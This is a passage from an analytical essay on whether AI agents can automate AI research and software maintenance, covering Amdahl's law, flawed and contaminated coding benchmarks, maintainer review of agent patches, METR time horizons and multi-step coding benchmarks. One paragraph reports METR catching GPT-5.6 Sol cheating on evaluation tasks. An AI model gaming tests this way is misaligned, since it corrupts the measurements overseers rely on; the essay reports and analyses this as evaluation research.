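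Other duties will be harder to turn into training tasks. A crash or a rollback leaves a record that a company could use to build tests of diagnosis and recovery. But a decision to postpone one repair in favour of another may not prove right or wrong for a year, and nobody learns what would have happened otherwise. For this reason, the writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, mechanical scoring biases benchmarks towards cut-and-dried tasks. His earlier essay, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, used OpenAI's records to estimate that its agents could complete research tasks of only about 15 minutes with 80 per cent reliability, while benchmark trends implied several hours. The two sets of tasks differ, so the results need not match, but a gap that large is hard to attribute to the tasks alone.

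### How far faster coding can speed up the whole

Even if agents learn every maintenance duty, AI progress might speed up only modestly, because building a better model also takes ideas, chips and time. Amdahl's law limits the overall speedup to twentyfold when people keep 5 per cent of the work, and to much less when coding is a smaller share of the total. In its formula, *p* is the share of the original working time that agents speed up, and *s* is how many times faster that share goes.

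If coding takes 40 per cent of the time on a job and becomes ten times faster, it then takes 4 per cent of the original time. The rest of the work still takes 60 per cent, so the whole job takes 64 per cent as long and is finished 1.56 times faster. Making coding a hundred times faster would raise this only to 1.66, and even instant coding would raise it only to 1.67, which is 1 divided by 0.60. The further gains are small because coding takes up only 6 per cent of the remaining time after the tenfold speedup.

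The formula can also be used to estimate how much of developers' work is writing code. If the developers on GitHub really wrote code eight times faster and shipped 30 per cent more, writing code would have been about 26 per cent of their work, well inside the range from the 2019 review. This is only a consistency check, since neither lines of code nor releases measure work well.

In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor apply the law to AI research. They write that if many stubborn bottlenecks remain, even a hundredfold speed-up of the parts that AI can do would produce only a small overall gain. They leave open whether such bottlenecks do remain. Two years earlier, the AI researchers interviewed by Owen (2024) in *Automation of AI R&D* considered engineering easier to automate than coming up with ideas,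 yet most expected that AI able to solve the engineering tests of the time would significantly accelerate the field.

### Judgement about what to try

Narayanan, Kapoor and a larger team tested agents' judgement by having them repeat research that people had finished but not published. For each of two papers, the original researchers wrote down the main question, and an agent got six days and thousands of dollars to answer it. The researchers then reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both, with marks of 2 and 1 out of 6, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*.

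The agents read the literature, set up their machines and ran hundreds of experiments without help. They did badly at deciding which hypothesis was worth a week of computing and at recognising when an approach had failed. Both dropped their most ambitious aims within a day. Both also finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent, so more money would not have helped. Two papers are a small sample, the reviewers knew that an AI had written them, and a better harness might fix some of these faults.

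Owen and Bye (2026) report a similar test at Epoch AI in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* They gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each and asked for a new way to improve a model after its main training. They compared the results with a recent human-invented method that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, after adjusting for the extra time it took. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until one scored better by chance.

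In this test, newer models that had probably seen the human paper in training still failed to match its result, which suggests that the agents lacked skill in carrying out ideas as well as in having them. Agents may therefore be worse at execution than critics assume when they say that only judgement is missing. These agents also could not implement a known research method well despite their high coding scores. Owen and Bye nonetheless describe recent progress as exceptionally fast.

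Agents do much better when people supply the goal and a way to measure it. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* describes an Anthropic experiment in which nine copies of Claude looked for ways in which a weak model could train a stronger one. A score of 0 meant that the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 that it reached its full ability. Two human researchers scored 0.23 after a week, and the agents reached 0.97 in five further days. But when Anthropic tried the winning method on one of its production models, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The agents had found what worked on the small models they were using. Knowing whether a result will carry over to a large model is part of the judgement that critics have in mind.

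The same limit appears in simpler systems. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released autoresearch, a program that lets agents adjust the training of a small model and keep whatever works. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* quotes him as saying that the adjustments are real but not yet ground-breaking research. They included changes to the random seed, the arbitrary number that starts a run, and any gain from those changes may be luck. In the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, the Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun says such efforts have produced minor improvements but no big creative leaps. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, answers that companies are now much closer to those leaps.

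Judgement may still be improving. In Anthropic's test of next steps, the company's best model of November 2025 beat the researcher's choice 51 per cent of the time, and its best model of April 2026 did so 64 per cent of the time. The rise is informative because both models faced the same 129 moments. The absolute scores are less informative because the researcher had made a known mistake at those moments, and almost any alternative looks good by comparison. On another 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 per cent of the time.

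### Computing power and the time experiments take

Better judgement would not remove the need to run experiments. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, argues in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* that adding agents brings diminishing returns, because a researcher gains a great deal from directing three or four agents, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Copies of the same model also tend to propose similar solutions. He expects the final bottlenecks to be the intuition of the best few researchers and the time experiments take.

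Money is another constraint. Lambert estimates that agents use less than a million dollars' worth of computing a day for local improvements, and he doubits that companies will give them billions of dollars' worth to develop models from end to end. People will keep deciding which projects get computing. He also distinguishes improving one score from improving a general model, where a gain in one ability can damage others and the best researchers have to balance many measures at once.

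OpenAI agrees with much of this. In its September report, it expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the important bottlenecks, and it calls computing power another limiting factor that may matter more as other obstacles shrink. Its researchers still value agents highly. In a later survey, OpenAI asked them how much of their team's computing power they would trade to keep the best coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 30 per cent. People whose work depended only on computing power would give up none of it. However, the trade was hypothetical and covered only three months.

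### Why the ceiling can move

People disagree about the inputs to Amdahl's law, not the arithmetic. The ceiling of 1.67 holds only if *p*, the share of the work being sped up, stays at 40 per cent and the rest gets no faster.

The value of *p* can grow as agents take on other kinds of work. If their share of the work rises from 40 to 80 per cent and they remain ten times faster than people, the overall speed-up rises from 1.56 to 3.57. OpenAI found that its researchers used agents more in every category of research work between January and August 2026, including monitoring runs and technical help, but high-level planning remained a minimal part of the agents' output. This pattern is consistent with *p* growing towards a limit, though the amount of text an agent writes is a poor measure of how much work it has taken over.

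Dean Ball's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, published in Hyperdimensional, assumes that much AI research can be reduced to software engineering, which would make *p* large from the start. Narayanan has replied to this kind of reasoning, most recently in a note of September 2026. He expects people to hand agents anything they understand well enough to specify as a task, and to keep the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to formalise. He sets aside the failures in his own team's study because agents might soon overcome them. He thinks that automating every task would still not automate the process, and that automating the process would not guarantee faster progress.

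How much this matters depends on how much of the total work falls between tasks. If it is 40 per cent, the speed-up can never exceed 2.5 times. If it is 10 per cent, the limit is ten times, and AI development could become dramatically faster with people still in charge of every transition. A permanent human bottleneck is therefore compatible with much of what Anthropic predicts. Answering a reader in his newsletter, Import AI, Clark concedes that Amdahl's law may apply, but he expects people to do the remaining work better when they can concentrate on it. He also thinks that progress in engineering alone would produce much faster companies.

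Agents can also shorten work that they do not take over, because better engineering makes experiments faster. Suppose coding takes 40 per cent of the time, waiting for experiments 30 per cent and judgement 30 per cent. Agents code ten times faster and write training software that halves the waiting. The three parts now take 4, 15 and 30 per cent of the original time, so the whole job is about twice as fast, which exceeds the limit of 1.67 times that applies when only coding speeds up. Lambert accepts the principle and calls such gains lasting improvements in the rate and scale of experiments.

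Anthropic asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The company warns that the result depends on how inefficient the starting program is and does not represent a real training speed-up. Frontier companies have already worked hard to optimize their main training software, so it probably has much less inefficiency to remove. At OpenAI, the number of experiments per researcher, counting only those who ran experiments, reached a record in August 2026, but the company had also acquired many more chips.

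The most direct evidence against a hard limit comes from METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that the pace of progress had roughly doubled and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, think the data behind the wider debate are shakier than most people realise and that experiments are the best way to improve them. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that Anthropic removed the most useful evidence from METR's published report, so outsiders cannot check this part of the case.

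### Questions that evidence could answer

The two sides make different predictions on at least eight points.

1. When a model's benchmark score rises, do maintainers find its changes more useful on problems that nobody has prepared as a test?
2. Can the models that resolve the most issues also build on their own earlier changes for months?
3. Can agents find and rank faults before anyone reports them? Engineers could compare an agent's list with the faults that later caused outages.
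4. Do agents choose better experiments as they become better programmers? Researchers could repeat the tests with unpublished papers on each new generation of models.
5. When an agent rewrites its own harness, do the gains last?
6. How large is *p*, and where does its growth stop? Epoch AI's list of research tasks offers a way to estimate it, if companies record how many hours people spend on each task and how much of it agents can do.
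7. Do the savings that agents find on small models make experiments cheaper at frontier scale, and does AI progress speed up as a result?
8. If agents take over releases and repairs, can people still catch bad changes in time without becoming the slowest part of the process?

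## Do benchmark scores measure real engineering skill?

By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to limits in the models or flaws in the benchmark. It had at least six experienced engineers examine each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. When an engineer reported a flaw, another team checked the report.

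They found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of these tasks. In 35.5 per cent, the tests were too narrow and required some detail of the original solution that was not in the issue. In 18.8 per cent, the tests were too wide and checked for behaviour not specified in the issue. The other 5.1 per cent had assorted problems.

### Correct patches that fail

The tests for the task pylint-4551, for example, are too narrow. Pylint, a program that checks Python code, includes a tool called pyreverse that draws diagrams of a project. A user complained that pyreverse ignored type hints, the notes in Python code that give the kind of value a variable should hold. The programmer who fixed this wrote a new function named `get_annotation`, and the project's new tests import that function by name, but the user's issue doesn't mention the name. If a model solves the problem with a function called anything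 else, its patch fails because the tests stop with an import error. Jimenez and colleagues tried to filter out tasks of this kind when they built SWE-bench, and three developers later reviewed each task for the Verified set, but neither check removed this one.

The tests for sympy-18199, a task from a Python library for algebra, are too broad. The original pull request fixed three separate bugs in the same function, and the tests check all three, but the task describes only one. OpenAI's models often fixed that bug and then failed because of the other two.

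OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4 per cent figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But even if every other task is sound, 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16.4 per cent, are faulty. OpenAI considers these extremely difficult or impossible for any model or person to pass, so someone working only from the issues would struggle to score much above 84 per cent. Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9 per cent, so it must have passed at least 50 of the faulty tasks, either by guessing what the tests required or by remembering it.

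### Remembered answers

OpenAI first noticed signs of contamination in its own GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One of them, django-14725, requires an `edit_only` parameter that is not explicitly requested in the issue. The model's written reasoning included a note that Django might have added this parameter around version 4.1.

To find out how common this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had each task's description, tests and original solution, and it could vary its questions over 15 turns. Another model graded how much detail about the task each answer revealed. For the worst cases, OpenAI also checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much itself.

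All three models had seen at least some of the answers. From a fragment of one issue, GPT-5.2-Chat named the right file and function and wrote the condition that fixed the bug. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment from another project verbatim. Gemini 3 Flash was given only the label django-11099, which belongs to the username bug described earlier, and produced the new pattern ending in `\Z` and the line numbers of the change.

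These examples prove that the models had seen solutions, but not how much this raised their scores. OpenAI found that models were more likely to succeed on problems they had seen, because they had details that the issues left out. That advantage would be of little use in maintaining the private code in an AI company's toolchain, because new faults in that code have no published fixes.

### The replacement benchmark

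OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks from public and private codebases. Within eight months, the best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit that followed. An automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. Coding agents investigated each one by running the tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. Five engineers also reviewed each task. The agent-assisted review classified 200 tasks as broken (27.4 per cent of the benchmark), and the engineers classified 249 (34.1 per cent). OpenAI put the true figure at about 30 per cent and withdrew its recommendation.

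Faulty tasks can understate a model's skill, when strict tests or vague descriptions make good patches fail, or overstate it, when weak tests let incomplete patches pass. The engineers considered weak tests the main problem in 9.4 per cent of all SWE-Bench Pro tasks, compared with 4.1 per cent in the review with agents. Contamination also overstates skill, but OpenAI found much less of it in this benchmark, and no model could reproduce a complete solution word for word.

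These errors do not simply cancel out. If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, a model can earn at most 70 points from the sound ones, so at least ten points of a score of 80.3 come from tasks where a pass means little. Contamination can also look like progress, because companies train newer models on newer data, which may include more of the answers. But OpenAI found so little contamination that a rise of 57 points in eight months is hard to explain this way. Models very probably did become much better at this kind of task.

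### Whether maintainers would accept the patches

Even a good test checks only how the code behaves. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four active maintainers reviewed 296 patches by AI agents as if they were submissions to their projects. Two worked on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library; one on Sphinx, a documentation generator; and one on pytest, a testing tool. The patches covered 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and came from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR mixed in 47 of the original human solutions and did not tell the maintainers who wrote each patch.

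The maintainers accepted 68 per cent of the human patches, although the projects had accepted all of them years before. METR took this as a sign of how subjective the decisions were and measured the agents against that rate, so a model with 34 per cent of its patches accepted, for example, scored 50 per cent. After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were still 24 percentage points below their test scores on average. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that had passed the tests.

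Maintainers who rejected a patch chose one of three main reasons: it did not solve the problem, it broke other code, or its code was poor, for instance because it was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. The reasons changed as the models improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more patches that passed without properly solving the problem. They accepted only slightly more patches from Claude Opus 4 than from 3.7 Sonnet, but many of Opus 4's failures were now only about code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on quality, while GPT-5's code quality was much weaker than that of Anthropic's models.

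Poor style may matter less in code that only agents will read, but a patch that breaks something else matters just as much, and more if no person is watching.

The agents had an important disadvantage in this comparison because they got only one attempt, whereas a human contributor normally revises a patch after the first review. METR thinks better instructions or some feedback could fix many of the problems, and it does not claim that agents are incapable of passing review. The maintainers also worked without their usual automatic checks and might have recognised the human patches. However, METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents.

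The maintainers also looked at 31 patches, covering 27 issues, that had failed the tests. They found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid fix. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit, but OpenAI deliberately looked at the tasks that models failed most often. METR's sample was small and not random.

It is much less clear whether the gap is growing. Test scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than acceptance rates, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR counted only models that were the best available when released, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a difference.

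### Whether AI makes programmers faster

Between February and June 2025, METR ran a controlled trial to measure how much AI helped experienced programmers. Sixteen open-source developers worked on 246 real tasks, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each one. The tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI. Dubach recounts in *93% of developers use AI coding tools* that the developers thought they had been 20 per cent faster. The best models could resolve 40 to 52 per cent of SWE-bench Verified at the time, so many people had expected a clear gain.

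That result is now out of date. METR (2026) repeated the trial, starting in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part before. They worked on more than 800 tasks.

| Group | Change in time per task with AI | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19 per cent longer | 2 to 39 per cent longer |
| Returning developers, from August 2025 | 18 per cent shorter | 38 per cent shorter to 9 per cent longer |
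| New developers, from August 2025 | 4 per cent shorter | 15 per cent shorter to 9 per cent longer |

METR considers the newer figures unreliable, mainly because some developers and tasks are missing from them. Some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of those who did take part said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from 150 to 50 dollars an hour, which probably put off some people. Developers who worked on something else while an agent was running also found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

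The true gain is probably larger than METR's late 2025 trial suggests, but nobody knows by how much, because no reanalysis can measure AI's effect on tasks that developers never submitted. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speed-up of 6 per cent across the whole sample and 12 per cent on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The developer who gained most was 25 per cent faster.

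METR proposed several replacements, including shorter and better-paid trials, giving everyone the same tasks, and assigning each developer to work either entirely with AI or entirely without it. The more recent figures rely largely on people's own estimates. *Developers Won't Work Without AI, and That's Starting to Worry Researchers*, from VibecodedThis, reproduces a METR chart in which technical workers say that AI made their work 1.6 to 2.1 times as valuable in early 2026. METR later spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, where users of the company's strongest internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). Anthropic's staff were using far better models than the developers studied in early 2025, but self-reports are poor evidence of the size of a gain, because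 those developers misjudged even whether AI was helping them.

### How METR estimates time horizons

Scores on a fixed set of tasks stop being informative once models pass nearly all of them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) proposed measuring models in units of human working time instead, a scale with no upper limit.

METR pays skilled professionals to do a task and records how long the successful ones take. An agent then tries each task six times. Agents generally fail more often on longer tasks, and METR fits a curve to the results, in which the chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* hours is

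`1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)`

Here *h* is the time horizon and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When the task length *t* equals *h*, the agent succeeds half the time. If *b* is 1, the agent succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks a quarter as long as its time horizon. Claude Mythos Preview roughly fits this pattern, with an 80 per cent horizon of about 4 hours and a 50 per cent horizon of at least 16 hours.

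METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, not how long the agent runs. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The people who were timed were new to the code, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who knows the project might need far less. A 50 per cent success rate is an average across tasks of that length, not the chance of success on each one. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third.

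The figures below come from METR's measurements, as reported by Lee (2026) in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Cotra (2026) in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, and Anthropic.

| Model | Release | Time horizon at 50 per cent success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
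| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours |

Time horizons have recently doubled about every four months, faster than Cotra, who works at METR, had expected. In January 2026 she forecast that the best model would reach a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Less than two months later, she thought that forecast was much too low.

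### Why the measure ran out of long tasks

To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks that the model can do and tasks that it can't. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that the tasks behind the original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number taking eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31. Only five of the 228 take 16 hours or more, so METR labels any measurement above 16 hours unreliable.

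The shortage was already visible with Claude Opus 4.6, whose time horizon had a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Lee pointed out in April that the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artefact. Small choices in the analysis also began to matter more. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a mistake in how the curve was fitted lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent and those of older models by less.

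Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on tasks when it tested the model in June 2026. The model's horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours if it left them out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

Even precise time horizons would be hard to extrapolate. The statistician Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, while beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models passed the 30-minute mark some time ago, and each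 doubling since then has required a larger improvement in ability than the earlier doublings did. This makes the recent pace more impressive, but a straight line on METR's chart does not represent equal steps in skill.

A more basic objection is that the tasks are unlike real work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers. He cites differences that METR itself had listed: a program scores every task, no task involves working with others, and very few penalize mistakes or limit the resources an agent can use. He also objects that METR took its human times from a small and biased group. These are good reasons not to read a 16-hour horizon as two days of a maintainer's job, but weaker reasons to dismiss the trend, since METR used the same kind of tasks for old and new models and the horizon grew more than 200-fold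 in three years.

METR has begun to address both the shortage and the objection. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents results from an expanded set of METR's tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the set includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some abilities are still growing exponentially. Models did worse where the work required judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, for instance, its staff found none of the designs useful. Even so, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, whereas a year earlier it had rated models "clearly below the bar".

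### Benchmark tasks and real tasks

AI companies now publish some figures on the work their staff give to agents, which can be roughly compared with the curve. In October 2026, agents at OpenAI completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight. On that curve, a model with a 16-hour horizon and a *b* of 1 should complete about 84 per cent of three-hour tasks and 73 per cent of six-hour tasks.

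Much of this gap could arise because OpenAI's hours are estimated for researchers who know the code, while METR's come from contractors who did not. If a job takes an outsider five times as long, OpenAI's three-hour and six-hour tasks correspond to 15 and 30 hours on METR's scale, where the curve gives success rates of 52 and 35 per cent, close to what OpenAI observed. The factor of five is an assumption, and OpenAI's newest models may have horizons longer than 16 hours, but the calculation shows that the two sets of figures need not conflict.

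The same assumption works less well for short tasks. It predicts that agents will succeed 80 per cent of the time on jobs that take an insider 48 minutes. Naam estimates that they reach that rate only on jobs of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after he allows for unclear instructions and broken tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. Agents at these companies seem to fail a fair number of short tasks for reasons that have little to do with length. This is a serious weakness for self-maintenance, because most upkeep consists of short jobs and somebody has to notice when one goes wrong.

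Success also varies with the kind of work. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, OpenAI's agents succeeded on 69 per cent of communication tasks and 58 per cent of analytical tasks between August and October, but on only 43 per cent of tasks that involved building research infrastructure. Of the three, building infrastructure is the closest both to maintaining a toolchain and to what coding benchmarks test.

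### Which scores the companies use in late 2026

The best-known public coding benchmarks can no longer reliably separate the strongest models. Anthropic describes SWE-bench as saturated. OpenAI recommends neither SWE-bench Verified nor SWE-Bench Pro. A score of 80.3 per cent on SWE-Bench Pro is already higher than the share of its tasks that are sound. Other benchmarks have problems too. Epoch AI has begun publishing reviews of benchmarks, and Zvi notes in *AI #196* that some common ones have severe issues.

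OpenAI increasingly relies on private tests for safety decisions. One uses bugs from OpenAI's own research, so the answers aren't published, and it is closer to toolchain maintenance than anything in SWE-bench. But outsiders can't inspect the tasks, and outside engineers were essential to finding the faults in the public benchmarks. OpenAI wants experienced developers to write new benchmarks from scratch instead of adapting old pull requests, whose tests were meant to check only one particular change.

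### A measurement that would settle the question

Comparing costs is one way to avoid arbitrary pass marks. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a person get the same improvement for the same money. The agent is cheaper below that budget, and the person is cheaper above it. METR tried this on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where people spend roughly 2,500 dollars' worth of work on each 1 per cent gain in speed. Six models, given up to 10,000 dollars per attempt, had expenditure horizons from zero to 3,300 dollars. GPT-5.5 made a real gain of about 1 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8 one of about 1.5 per cent, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise.

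This method counts failed attempts and computing costs, which benchmarks usually leave out, but it only works for tasks whose results can be timed. Most maintenance has no such result, so people have to judge it.

The best test would be a larger and fairer version of METR's study with maintainers. Researchers would take new issues from active projects, so that no model could have seen the answers, and would include some that maintainers should reject. Agents and human developers would work on the same issues with the same access, and both would revise their patches after review. Maintainers would decide which patches to accept without knowing who wrote them. The researchers would then follow the accepted changes for at least six months and count how many caused new faults or had to be undone.

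Researchers would need to repeat METR's review with several generations of models and many more patches. METR had 30 to 63 test-passing patches per model, which gives a standard error of 6 to 9 percentage points for an acceptance rate near 50 per cent. With 400 patches per model, the standard error would be about 2.5 points, small enough to show whether a ten-point gain on a benchmark brings a similar gain in accepted work. If it does, and the accepted changes last as well as those by human developers, benchmark scores are a good guide to engineering skill. If scores keep rising while acceptance stalls or developers have to undo more changes, models are mostly getting better at passing tests.

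## Can agents keep a codebase working over many changes?

A maintainer who accepts a patch has judged a single change. A toolchain needs thousands of changes over its life, and each one builds on the earlier ones. Unnoticed faults can build up, as can code that works but is so repetitive or tangled that it makes every later change slower and more likely to break something.

Small risks add up over many changes. If each change is safe with probability *p*, and the changes are independent, the chance that *n* changes in a row are all safe is *pⁿ*. For 100 changes, that is about 37 per cent if *p* is 0.99 and about 90 per cent if *p* is 0.999. Yet agents with these two values of *p* would look almost equally good on a benchmark of 500 separate tasks, where the first would fail about five and the second would fail one or none.

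Tests and review improve these odds by catching faults before later work depends on them. If one change in 100 is faulty and the checks catch nine faults out of ten, only one change in 1,000 does damage, and the chance of a clean run rises from 37 to 90 per cent. If the checks catch only a third of faults, the chance rises to just 51 per cent. Anthropic estimates that its automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. More checks help only if they miss different faults. If an agent misreads a request and then writes a test from the same misreading, the faulty code will pass.

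Rollback reduces the time that faults stay in the code. If one change in 100 introduces a fault and nobody fixes any, the faults keep accumulating. If the maintainer finds and undoes each faulty change ten changes later, the code contains a tenth of a fault on average, however long the project lasts. In a well-run codebase, new faults keep appearing, but the maintainer removes them as fast as they appear. Undoing a change gets harder once other changes rely on it.

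The calculation assumes that a fault doesn't affect the next change. If faults make later changes more likely to fail, agents will do worse over long runs than the calculation predicts. Several recent benchmarks test this by making agents build on their own earlier work.

### Scores on long runs of changes

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark first released as EvoClaw, draws on the release histories of seven open-source projects in five programming languages. It groups the developers' changes into 98 milestones, each a coherent piece of functionality. An agent receives the requirements for each milestone after finishing its prerequisite milestones, and works in the same codebase throughout. Hidden tests check the code after each milestone.

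The score is the harmonic mean of recall and precision. Recall is the share of the newly required tests that the agent makes pass. Precision is roughly the number of tests it fixed divided by the number it fixed plus the number it broke. The harmonic mean is low if either value is low, so an agent can't score well by adding features while breaking old ones.

The leading models of early 2026 scored above 80 per cent when every milestone started from the developers' code. When they had to continue from their own code, the best score was 38 per cent, by Claude Opus 4.6, and no model fully completed more than 13.4 per cent of the milestones. On scikit-learn, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 93.2 per cent to 21.1 per cent.

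The agents kept adding the requested features at a nearly constant rate, but they broke existing functions faster than they repaired them. In *EvoClaw*, Deng and Chen projected that Opus 4.6 would level off at about 45 per cent however long it continued. The slowdown is clear in the data, but the 45 per cent figure is much less certain because the type of curve they fitted always levels off.

Agents did somewhat better in *SWE-Chain* (2026), where they had to produce successive releases of nine Python packages. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 60.8 per cent of the tests for new behaviour, but for every four of those it passed, it broke about one test that had worked before. An older benchmark, *SWE-EVO* (2025), also uses whole releases as tasks but scores each one separately, so mistakes can't carry over.

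### The newest models on chains of 20 requests

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, ran a much larger test with newer models in November. They turned the histories of 140 Python projects into 280 chains of 20 requests. The agent got each request in a new conversation, along with the code it had produced by the end of the previous request. Hidden tests checked the code at every step, but the agent wasn't told the results. Ten models made eight attempts at each chain.

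On average, the agents finished 51 per cent of the chains with every test passing. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with 66.7 per cent, GPT-6 Astra finished 53.2 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.8 came last, with 39.2 per cent. Agents completed about 95 per cent of requests when given them one at a time.

The drop from 95 to 51 per cent is no worse than the formula predicts. If an agent has a 95 per cent chance of completing each of 20 independent requests, it will complete all of them only 36 per cent of the time. The agents made no mistakes in just under 40 per cent of attempts, and they finished more chains than that because they sometimes repaired earlier damage.

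The individual requests inside the chains give better evidence that mistakes compound. The agents completed only 66 to 84 per cent of these requests, depending on the model. The table shows how often a request succeeded, by the number of earlier requests still failing when the agent started it.

| Model | No earlier failures | One | Two | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96.5% | 93.6% | 91.9% | 78.1% |
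| Claude Opus 5 | 95.8% | 92.2% | 86.0% | 61.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.9% | 89.4% | 78.3% | 69.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 93.3% | 88.2% | 84.4% | 81.0% |

Part of this decline occurs because harder projects produce more failures at every stage. To account for this, Cuadron and Gupta also gave agents the same requests on the developers' code. The agents failed 9 to 19 percentage points less often there than on code with an unrepaired mistake. An agent that leaves a mistake unrepaired is therefore more likely to fail at later requests.

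The models are improving quickly, though. Judging by their shares of faultless attempts, Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, made a mistake on about 6 per cent of requests, and Opus 5.5, released in September, did so on about 3 per cent. At the 3 per cent rate, an agent without outside checks would still complete 100 such requests without a mistake only about one time in 20. If the rate kept halving every four months, it would fall to one in 1,000 in about 20 months, but two models from one company are weak evidence for a forecast. The requests also average roughly 400 changed lines each, and many maintenance jobs are much smaller.

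### Missed mistakes and untidy code

An agent's own code might be hard to build on because it contains mistakes, or because it is poorly designed even where it works. Better checks would help with mistakes but do little to improve its design.

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated the two causes in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* They collected 100 sequences of three changes from 50 Python projects. Agents made the second and third changes twice, once starting from the developers' code and once from their own, with everything else the same. Over 1,996 such pairs, agents succeeded 5.6 percentage points less often on their own code. The gap grew to 14 points when success also required passing all the earlier tests.

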